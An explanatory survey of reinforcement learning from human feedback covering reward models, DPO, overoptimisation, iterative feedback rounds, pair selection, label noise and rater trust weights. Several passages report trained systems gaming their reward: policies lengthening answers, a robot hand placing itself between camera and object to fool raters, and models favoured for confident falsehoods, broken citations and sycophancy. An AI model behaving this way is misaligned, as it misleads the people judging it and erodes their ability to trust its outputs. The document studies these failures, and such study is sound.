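# Repeated human feedback and reward updating in machine learning, and the effects of trust

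## How a model learns from repeated human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to define, such as a helpful answer or a tactful refusal. Developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the primary way of fine-tuning large language models before release, and named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as models trained with it.

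Human feedback is now used alongside AI feedback and automatic checkers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the role of each in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, which costs far less, but the model's biases pass into training, so many systems keep some human supervision. Automatic checkers can reward a correct proof or a working program without a judge, but they don't measure helpfulness, tone or most of what people mean by safety. Human judgment still matters most for tasks that no program can check. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method for such "fuzzy" tasks that pauses training to collect an expert's written comments and updates the reward model from them. Its experiments used a strong language model in place of the expert.

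In practice, developers repeat this process in rounds. In each round, people judge the newly trained model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train it again. Another round can correct errors from earlier rounds, but it can also compound them, because each round's model produces the outputs that people see in the next. Whether errors shrink or grow depends largely on how much the system relies on each person's judgment and how much each person believes the model.

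### One round, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. It starts as a copy of the base policy, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on well-written example answers. Each round begins when the policy generates two answers to the same prompt. A rater then picks the better one. A rater is any person whose judgment is used in training, whether a paid annotator, an expert or a user.

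Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Raters could also score each answer, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores.

Thousands of these choices then have to become a score that a training algorithm can raise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It supposes that every output has a hidden quality r, its reward, and that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two rewards:

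P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 88% when A's is 2 points higher. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 points to every reward would change no prediction, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

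The reward model is the network that supplies these numbers. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single score. For each recorded choice they compute

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the network to lower it. If the network already puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard. After many such corrections the reward model approximates the true reward, which is whatever the raters or designers want. Nobody can observe the true reward directly.

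The round ends with the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers, obtains their scores from the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more probable. If score were all that counted, the policy could drift anywhere that the reward model happened to rate highly. The standard objective therefore charges for movement:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

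KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the base policy. The KL is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

A smaller β lets small differences in score move the policy further from its starting point, which reduces the variety of its answers. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, equally likely at first, and one scores 1 point higher. The optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 52.5% when β is 10, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99.9% when β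 is 0.1.

Developers do not always rely on the KL penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic study, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty's strength at 0.001. The KL divergence in their runs usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected they could have done without it.

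Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the formula for the best policy for the reward. If the best policy multiplies base probabilities by e^(r/β), then the reward of an answer equals β × log(policy probability / base probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt. Substituting the result into the loss above expresses it in terms of probabilities under the policy and the base policy. Developers can then train the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without sampling answers during training. The policy serves as an implicit reward model, and β still sets how closely it must stay to the base.

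### Why one round is not enough

A reward model learns from the outputs of one policy and then scores the outputs of another, and the two policies can diverge quickly. Suppose the base policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 1 point above everything else. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution raises that answer from 1% of outputs to more than 99%. Raters saw hardly any examples of it, so its score is mostly extrapolation, and if the extra point was a mistake, almost all of the trained policy's outputs now reflect that mistake.

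Optimisation also reinforces such mistakes, because among answers of equal true quality, the ones that the reward model overrates get the largest boost. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not guarantee a good policy, as Liu and colleagues stress. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model will reward length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

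Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the true reward stops rising or falls. To measure it with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a simulation. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the raters, and its score counted as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

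R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The constant a captures the early gains, and b captures the damage that builds up with distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons helped too, although below about 2,000 the reward models hardly beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the curve. It only halted the policy earlier on the same path, a result that Gao and colleagues thought might be sensitive to their training settings.

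DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and its relatives. Because these methods have no reward model to track, the study measured win rates, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers a model's output.

There is a limit to how much one batch of comparisons can improve true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL that developers allow or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%. Allowing more KL than the data support doesn't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter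 gold model, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

The proof assumes that developers pick the pairs before they know anything about the rewards, which is reasonably accurate for a single round. In a second round, the pairs come from a policy shaped by earlier judgments. Raters can then compare good answers that were rare in the first batch, and the ceiling no longer applies as stated.

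### From Pong to weekly updates

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered the single-round problem before the method was used for chatbots, while training agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. While the agent practised, raters compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model retrained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function.

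The team then tested a version that gathered all its comparisons at the start, and it performed poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had seen only early play and had learned only part of what the game rewards. Rater error cannot explain the failure, because a program produced the labels in that test from the true score. When the comparisons were spread across training, agents with the same kind of labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the real score.

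Bai and colleagues brought the idea to a chat assistant and organised it into distinct rounds. Raters held open-ended conversations with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. For about five weeks the team refreshed the system roughly weekly. It put its best current policies in front of raters, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies on the combined set. (Which data and which model to carry forward is a choice with consequences of its own.)

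An earlier test had given the team a reason to collect fresh data. They had split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored it higher than the other did. The team attributed this to a shortage of data on high-scoring answers, the kind a well-trained policy gives. New comparisons from the latest policies would supply that data. RLHF also narrows the range of a policy's outputs, which could leave raters with little variety to judge, so the team deployed several snapshots from different stages of training at once.

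Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained in the weekly rounds, but it had also learned from more data and with better settings. A controlled experiment removed both advantages. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from the initial model. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split equally between the initial model, the weekly rounds and rejection sampling, in which the system generates several replies (most often 16) and shows the rater those that the reward model scores highest. Raters preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

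For the same number of comparisons, newer and better outputs therefore made better training data. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because rejection sampling had also supplied stronger replies, and it tested only helpfulness. The pool of raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved. Later comparisons were also harder for the reward model to judge correctly. Its accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the initial model and 67% on those from the weekly rounds, where both replies tended to be good.

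Updating after every comparison would keep the reward model closest to the current policy, but updating a large language model takes a lot of compute, so weekly batches are a compromise. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore holds the policy fixed while collecting a large batch of comparisons, then updates it on all the data collected so far.

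Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their curve holds, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two would add 0.69 × b × d, and going from two to four would add the same amount again. The calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up, but the team tested neither assumption. Extra rounds also leave the constant a unchanged in this calculation, so they don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise in the reward model.

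More rounds of feedback don't correct an error that raters make every time. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, while raters judged it from flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because raters could not tell the difference from that angle. A second round with the same camera would have rewarded the same behavior and added more data in its favor.

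### Trust in the rater and trust in the model

The word "trust" has two senses in this field. The system's trust in a rater is a number. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats all raters alike, but Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability w:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × (r(A) − r(B)))

With the same reward gap of 1 point, a rater with w = 2 picks the better answer about 88% of the time, and a rater with w = 1 about 73%. A rater with w = 0 chooses at random, so the choice carries no information. A rater with a negative w tends to pick the worse answer, so the system should count the choice as a vote for the other answer. This makes w a trust weight, which sets how much a rater's judgments count and in which direction. Bai and colleagues vetted raters by spot-checking the quality of their writing, but counted every comparison equally instead of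 using trust weights. They later found that their own researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of choices.

A rater's trust in the model, by contrast, is the rater's willingness to believe or rely on its output, whether or not its accuracy justifies that. This trust changes the feedback before any weight is applied. Language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn that this can get them better ratings. The raters in the Anthropic study had instructions to reward honesty, yet they often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Each such choice raises the reward for looking well sourced, so the next policy will produce more replies of this kind. Sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's view even when that view is wrong, can grow in a similar way.

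A system that handles one kind of trust well can still fail at the other. Suppose it gives higher trust weights to raters who agree with one another more often. If most raters believe a fluent falsehood, a careful rater who also believes it will receive a high weight, and the next reward model will learn the falsehood more firmly.

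## Choosing what to ask raters, and dealing with noisy answers

Human judgments are the expensive part of a round, so developers have to choose carefully which prompts to use, which answers to pair, what kind of reply to ask for, and how many raters to put on each item. They then train on the raters' replies, some of which are wrong. Collecting more labels averages out some of these errors but not others.

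### Prompts and forms of feedback

Most research on choosing what to ask raters takes the prompts as given. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, used up to 200,000 prompts in random order and chose only which two answers to show for each. Researchers who do select prompts tend to look for difficult ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method that favours prompts on which the policy spreads its probability over many answers. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a system that sends human raters the items that are hardest to label. Human mistakes also cluster among those items, and the paper warns that this makes the wrong labels more likely to carry over into later iterations.

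The form of feedback limits how much information each judgment can carry. A choice between A and B carries at most one bit. Asking how much better the winner is adds a little more and shows which choices to rely on. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again. They picked the same side in 74% of the pairs they had first called "much better", but in only 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers then trained and tested their reward model on only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 usable judgments.

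*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) measures the strength of preferences differently, by asking which of two preferences is stronger. Raters then don't need to agree on what "much better" means.

A correction, in which the rater rewrites the answer, takes far more time but can add an example to the reward model's training data that the policy would never have produced. Developers can treat it as a comparison in which the rater preferred the rewritten answer to the original. Corrections work best when the answer has something definite to fix. Liu and colleagues point out that tone, politeness and creativity rarely have a single correct response, so a rewrite shows only one of many acceptable answers. A written comment gives the reason for a preference, which would otherwise have to be inferred from many comparisons, but developers need a way to turn the comment into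 a score.

### Why random pairs waste labels

The usual way to make a pair is to sample two answers from the current policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration, because new kinds of answers come only from the policy's own randomness. If the best kind of answer to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, about two out of 10,000 comparisons will include it, and the reward model will learn almost nothing about it. The KL penalty doesn't help, since it holds the policy close to a base policy that rarely gives that answer.

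Passive sampling also produces pairs too similar to be worth a rater's time. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about watery vegetables is positive or negative. One possible pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Another is "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two doesn't show which sentiment is right, because both answers give the same one.

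The Bradley-Terry model gives a partial rule for finding informative pairs. If a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability p, the outcome has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a tie, about 0.10 when one answer is 2 reward points ahead, and under 0.02 when it is 4 points ahead, because the rater's choice becomes easier to predict as the gap grows. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore proposes asking about near-ties. But two paraphrases of the same answer are also a near-tie, and comparing them teaches the reward model little. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive the further condition that the answers must differ in ways that would move the reward model's parameters in a clear direction. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favour moderate gaps between varied answers, and find that comparing answers to different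 prompts makes labelling more efficient still.

Near-ties also carry a practical risk. The repeat judgments showed that raters contradict themselves most often on close calls. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for that randomness, but not for the consistent bias of a tired rater who settles every close call by picking the longer answer.

Optimistic methods add a bonus to the estimated reward of answers with little data, so that the policy tries them. Li and colleagues proved that one published form of this bonus, combined with the standard KL penalty, leads to the same policies as no bonus. Their corrected version raised win rates by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points over three rounds.

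Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a different fault, which they illustrate with three possible answers. One is worth 1 point and the other two are worth nothing. An optimistic algorithm that has not yet seen the good answer is unsure how much worse the two poor ones are, so it favours them. It then compares the poor answers with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, their theorem gives at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from the best one for 11,000 comparisons. To fix this, they draw one answer of each pair from the current policy and the other from the previous policy.

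### How PILAF picks pairs, and what selection saves

PILAF, the method of Feng and colleagues, is simple enough to follow in full, and its designers measured a saving in labels. It uses DPO's implicit reward, r = β × log(policy probability / base probability), to derive two variants of the current policy:

optimistic policy ∝ current policy × e^r

conservative policy ∝ current policy × e^(−r)

Suppose the current policy makes some answer 1,000 times as likely as the base policy does. With β at 0.1, r is 0.69. Before rescaling, the optimistic variant doubles the answer's probability and the conservative variant halves it. For a random half of the prompts, the system draws one answer from each variant, and for the rest it draws both from the current policy. A rater compares the two answers, and a DPO update follows.

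The variants compensate for a mismatch between the loss and the true objective. If the reward model puts a gap at 3 points when it is really 4, its predicted probability is 95% instead of 98%, so the mistake barely affects the loss. In the true objective, a one-point error matters equally whether the gap is wide or narrow. Drawing from the two variants produces more pairs with wide gaps, roughly in inverse proportion to how much each pair affects the loss. Feng and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the training step then points in the direction that most quickly increases the true reward minus the KL penalty.

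The test of PILAF used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a strong reward model in place of the raters. It covered the second round of training, because the variants are identical in the first, when the current policy is still the base policy. PILAF reached the rival methods' final reward with about 40% fewer labels. It also finished with a KL divergence of 25 from the base policy, against 35 for ordinary sampling. Generating the answers took about one and a half times as much compute as ordinary sampling.

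Asghari and colleagues report a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. Their reward model includes an ensemble of 100 small networks. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the system requests a comparison of the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000. That tenfold gain also reflects more frequent updating, since the new system updated after every 64 comparisons, while the baseline collected all of its comparisons from the initial model. The study's headline figure, a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, is extrapolated from fitted curves.

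*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty with less computation, by measuring how sharply the loss curves around the final layer's trained parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, many other parameter values would fit the data about equally well, so uncertainty is high. With 1,400 labels, a reward model trained on pairs chosen using this estimate predicted 59.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for one trained on random pairs. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and the paper does not evaluate the trained policy.

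Oh and colleagues, however, found that selecting pairs did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each selection cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent a benchmark loss in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which dropped nearly 10 points on average with random pairs because some runs collapsed. The method they tested picks the pairs with the widest implicit reward gaps, so the result provides little evidence about rules that target near-ties. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that an earlier selection method worked well on one model but did worse than random selection on another.

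Simulated raters supplied the labels in all of these experiments. In PILAF and the DeepMind study, they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a single set of preferences and no systematic biases. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test on simulated control tasks with labels from real crowd workers, in which no selection method beat the version of itself that chose questions at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which the reward models could not represent. The large savings are therefore best read as what selection could achieve with consistent raters.

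### Slips, disagreements and shared biases

Real raters' answers can be unreliable in three ways. A random slip is a choice the same person would not repeat, such as one caused by a misclick or a lapse of attention. An honest disagreement arises when two careful people want different things. A shared bias pushes most raters towards the same wrong answer, for instance when a false statement convinces them because it is fluently written.

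Agreement rates mix these together. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. *SocialArena* (2026) gave raters four possible labels instead of two. All three raters chose the same label for 39% of items and three different labels for 8%. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement among people and over 90% among language models on 300 prompts. The models' figure measures only their consistency with one another, which would also be high if they shared the same mistakes.

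To isolate slips, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters made the same choice both times in 68% of comparisons overall. Suppose each rater has a fixed preference and slips with probability e, independently each time. The probability that the two answers match, because both are right or both are slips, is (1 − e)² + e². Setting that equal to 68% gives e = 20%. This estimate is rough, since it rests on 75 comparisons and counts any change of mind as a slip.

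By the same formula, two people with identical tastes who each made a mistake 20% of the time would also agree on only 68% of pairs, which is close to what many studies find between different raters. An agreement rate therefore reveals little, and the reasons for the disagreements are more informative. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements by cause and found that most came from vague tasks or matters of style rather than simple noise.

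Treating such disagreement as noise can produce a one-sided policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, short answers then have a slightly higher reward, by 0.41. If the initial policy gives short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives short answers 98% of the time. Collecting more labels would not fix this, because it would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

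### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Slips have a predictable cost. If a share p of raters truly prefers A, and each label flips with probability e, the share of labels that favour A is

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

If a fraction p of labels favor A over B, A's lead is 2p − 1. Randomly flipping each label with probability e multiplies that lead by 1 − 2e, on average. Random error in the measured lead falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the smaller lead takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

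If the true split is 60 to 40, a lead of 20 points, about 100 labels are enough to make the lead twice its standard error. If 20% of labels flip, the split becomes 56 to 44, the lead falls to 12 points, and the same confidence requires about 280 labels, 2.8 times as many. If 40% flip, the lead falls to 4 points and the same confidence requires 2,500 labels, 25 times as many. If 50% flip, the lead disappears and no number of labels can recover it.

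A stays ahead as long as e is below 50% and the same for all items. Slips then slow learning but don't change which items the reward model eventually scores higher.

Using several raters per item can also reduce errors from slips. If each of three raters slips 20% of the time, their majority is wrong on about 10% of items. But the three labels might be more useful on three different pairs. By the formula above, each single label keeps 36% of the information in a clean one, so three of them are worth about 1.1 clean labels, while one majority vote is worth about 0.6. Repeated judgments also show which items divide people, and developers need them to estimate each rater's reliability. Meta has compared one rater per item with three on a production chat model.

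If raters share a bias strong enough to make them prefer the worse answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose it. Suppose answer B is truly 1 point better than A, but A is longer, and the raters' liking for length adds 1.5 points to A. They see A as half a point better and choose it 62% of the time. A majority of three raters picks A 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters does so more than 99% of the time. A's apparent lead is 24 percentage points, give or take 10 with 100 labels and give or take 1 with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the bias. Raters also agree more as a bias like this grows, so only evidence from outside the pool, such as a fact-check or a test of whether the advice worked, can reveal it.

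### What label noise does to the trained policy

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped between 0 and 40% of the labels in two datasets, trained policies on the result, and tested them on clean data. On one dataset, HH_Golden, where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained by ordinary DPO with clean labels beat its starting model in 87% of comparisons. That fell to 34% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 21% with 30% flipped.

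Random flips should not do this much damage. By the arithmetic above, a 10% random flip rate requires only about 1.6 times as many labels. Here, though, the researchers flipped the pairs that scored highest on a formula built from features such as answer length, so the errors all pushed in a consistent direction, much as a shared bias would.

The damage also depended on the measure. On the second dataset, UltraFeedback, the policy's implicit reward picked the better of two answers 68% of the time with clean labels and 52% with 40% flipped, barely above chance. The policy's win rate dropped from 67% to 56% as flips rose to 20%, then recovered to 64% at 40%. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, flipping half of the labels for preference strength removed all the information in them, yet accuracy on familiar data rose slightly in one version of the method. The researchers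 think the noise reduced overfitting. A developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed that the strength labels were worthless.

Existing human-labeled datasets may contain many errors. *RLTHF* flipped every label that its model's predictions contradicted, 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another, and the policies trained on the altered labels improved more. Some of the flipped labels were presumably mistakes, but others may have been honest minority preferences, which this kind of cleaning would erase.

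### A loss that corrects for flips

Developers can also leave the labels alone and change the loss. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, combines the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 20%, the loss for the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the opposite label gets −0.33. If A is truly better, the loss for "A is better" gets 1.33 in the 80% of cases where the label is correct and −0.33 in the 20% where it is flipped. Its average weight is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The average weight on the loss for "B is better" is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. Over many examples, the effects of the flipped labels cancel out, and training proceeds as if on clean data.

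The correction does not recover the lost information. At a 40% flip rate the weights are 3 and −2, so individual examples push the estimate strongly in opposite directions, and it still takes many more labels to settle. The correction also relies on the strong assumptions that every label flips with the same probability, regardless of its content, and that the developer knows that probability.

Xu and colleagues broke that assumption by making the flips depend on the item. With 10% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, robust DPO still won 83% of comparisons, against 34% for ordinary DPO, but with 20% flipped it won 54%. On UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, it picked the better answer only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

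Their own method estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using a small model that predicts flips from features of the two answers. Training alternates between this model and the policy. When the estimate for a pair exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed. In the tests with added flips, the small model used only the answers' lengths, although the researchers had also used other features to decide which labels to flip. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the method picked the better answer 79% of the time, against 65% for ordinary DPO and 64% for robust DPO.

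This works because most of the labels were still right. The method has no outside source of truth to check labels against, so it treats a label as flipped if it departs from the pattern the policy learns early in training. If most raters wrongly favour longer answers, the policy will learn that preference, and the method will treat the labels of raters who didn't share it as flipped.

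## Deciding how much to trust each rater

The corrections for flipped labels use the answers and the recorded choices, but not who made each choice. Knowing the rater is informative, because a rater who has often been wrong will probably be wrong again.

### When one rater should outvote five

Suppose six raters compare two answers to a factual question. One of them, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. The other five, each right 60% of the time, all pick B. A simple majority vote picks B. A better method converts each rater's accuracy p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the raters err independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds of the raters who chose each answer can be summed and the totals compared. The accurate rater contributes 2.20 in favour of A, and the other five contribute 5 × 0.405 = 2.03 in favour of B. A therefore has a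 54% probability of being right. If another rater with 60% accuracy picked B, B would become the more likely answer.

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, so their vote for B supports A as strongly as a vote for A from someone who is right 80% of the time.

The sum depends heavily on the raters judging independently. If the five weak raters all relied on the same misleading website, their votes count as about one vote, worth 0.405, and the probability of A rises to 86%. The sum also requires each rater's accuracy, which developers seldom know. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) lists three ways to estimate it. Developers can check raters against trusted answers, measure how often they agree with one another, or estimate the right answers and the raters' accuracy together.

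### What a trust weight changes

Adding up votes settles one comparison, but a reward model has to learn from thousands of comparisons, most of which only one person may have judged. The trust weight, written a_k for rater k, therefore multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model. It changes both the prediction and the effect of each label on the reward. Suppose the reward model puts A 1 point ahead of B, and a rater picks A. Training then moves the gap in proportion to a_k × (1 − the predicted probability of that choice):

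- With a trust weight of 1, the predicted probability is 73%, and the label widens A's lead with a force of 0.27.
- With a trust weight of 0, the label has no effect.
- With a trust weight of −1, the predicted probability is only 27%, and the label narrows A's lead with a force of 0.73. If the same rater had picked B, the label would have widened A's lead by 0.27, just as a trusted rater's choice of A would.

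Researchers also call a_k a rationality coefficient, because a rater with a high value nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward. A rater with an a_k of 0.5 picks the better answer 56% of the time when the rewards differ by half a point, and 88% of the time when they differ by 4 points. Some methods instead give each rater a fixed probability of reporting their choice correctly. If that probability is 80%, the rater reports the better answer 57% of the time at the smaller gap and 79% at the larger one. This model suits raters who misclick or answer without reading, since they make those mistakes even when one answer is far better, while the a_k model suits raters who find close calls hard.

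### Learning the reward and the trust weights together

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, which learns the reward and each rater's trust weight at the same time. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, the usual name in robotics for training on comparisons. The method extends PEBBLE, a 2021 system that trains simulated robots while raters compare clips of the robots' behaviour. It changes only the reward model's loss, and it doesn't need two raters to judge the same pair.

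After each label, the rater's trust weight changes in proportion to

(y − sigmoid(a_k × gap)) × gap

where the gap is r(A) − r(B), and y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if they picked B. Suppose the gap is 2 points and the rater's weight is 0, so the predicted probability of A is 50%. Picking A raises the weight by 1 unit and picking B lowers it by 1 unit (a unit is the learning rate, a small number). For a rater who chooses at random, the changes cancel out on average.

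When the weight is 1, the predicted probability of A is 88%. Picking A then adds only 0.24 units, while picking B subtracts 1.76. A rater who picks at random loses 0.76 units per label on average, so their weight falls back towards 0. A rater who picks A 88% of the time gains as much as they lose on average, so their weight stays at 1. A rater who usually picks B ends up with a negative weight.

This rule alone trained poorly, so Hosseini and colleagues added three safeguards. One fixes the scale of the trust weights, because halving every weight and doubling every reward gap would leave all predictions unchanged. The method compresses the weights to between −1 and 1, then divides them by the largest magnitude, so the strongest weight is always 1 or −1. All raters start with the same weight, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry step.

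Another safeguard further reduces the influence of raters with small trust weights. If three raters have a weight of 1 and a fourth has fallen to one eighth, the fourth rater's labels still move the reward roughly an eighth as much as the others' do. TriTrust-PBRL multiplies the reward loss by an extra factor proportional to the size of the trust weight, which cuts that influence to about one sixty-fourth. An adversarial rater, who consistently picks the worse option, keeps a large factor because the factor depends on the weight's size, not its sign.

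The last safeguard separates the two updates. The reward update holds the trust weights fixed, and the trust update holds the reward gaps fixed. Otherwise, training could lower the reward loss by shrinking the extra factor for any rater whose labels fit badly, instead of improving the reward.

Hosseini and colleagues tested these additions on Walker-Walk, a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk. Two raters were reliable, two chose at random and one was an adversary. Without the extra factor, performance levelled off at about 550 points, because the random raters still affected the reward as much as the reliable ones did. The full method reached about 950. A version that used fixed probabilities of correct reporting instead of trust weights learned more slowly, reached about 850, and fell to roughly 700 near the end.

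### Two opposite rewards that fit the same labels

The preference model uses the trust weight and the reward gap only through their product. A weight of 1 and a gap of 2 give the same prediction as a weight of −1 and a gap of −2. Reversing every reward and every trust weight therefore leaves the probability of every label unchanged. In the reversed solution, the worst behaviour has the highest reward, and the reliable raters appear to be adversaries. A policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn the opposite of what the designers wanted.

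More labels cannot resolve this ambiguity. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the normalised weights and the reward, except for this reversal and a harmless constant added to every reward.

The starting point determines which of the two solutions training reaches. In the stabilised version of the method, every reward starts at 0 and all raters start with equal trust, so the first update follows whichever side has more raters. Raters who agree with that direction gain trust, which strengthens it further. If the reward model instead starts with large random gaps between rewards, it already ranks behaviours before any rater has judged them, and raters who happen to agree with that ranking gain trust.

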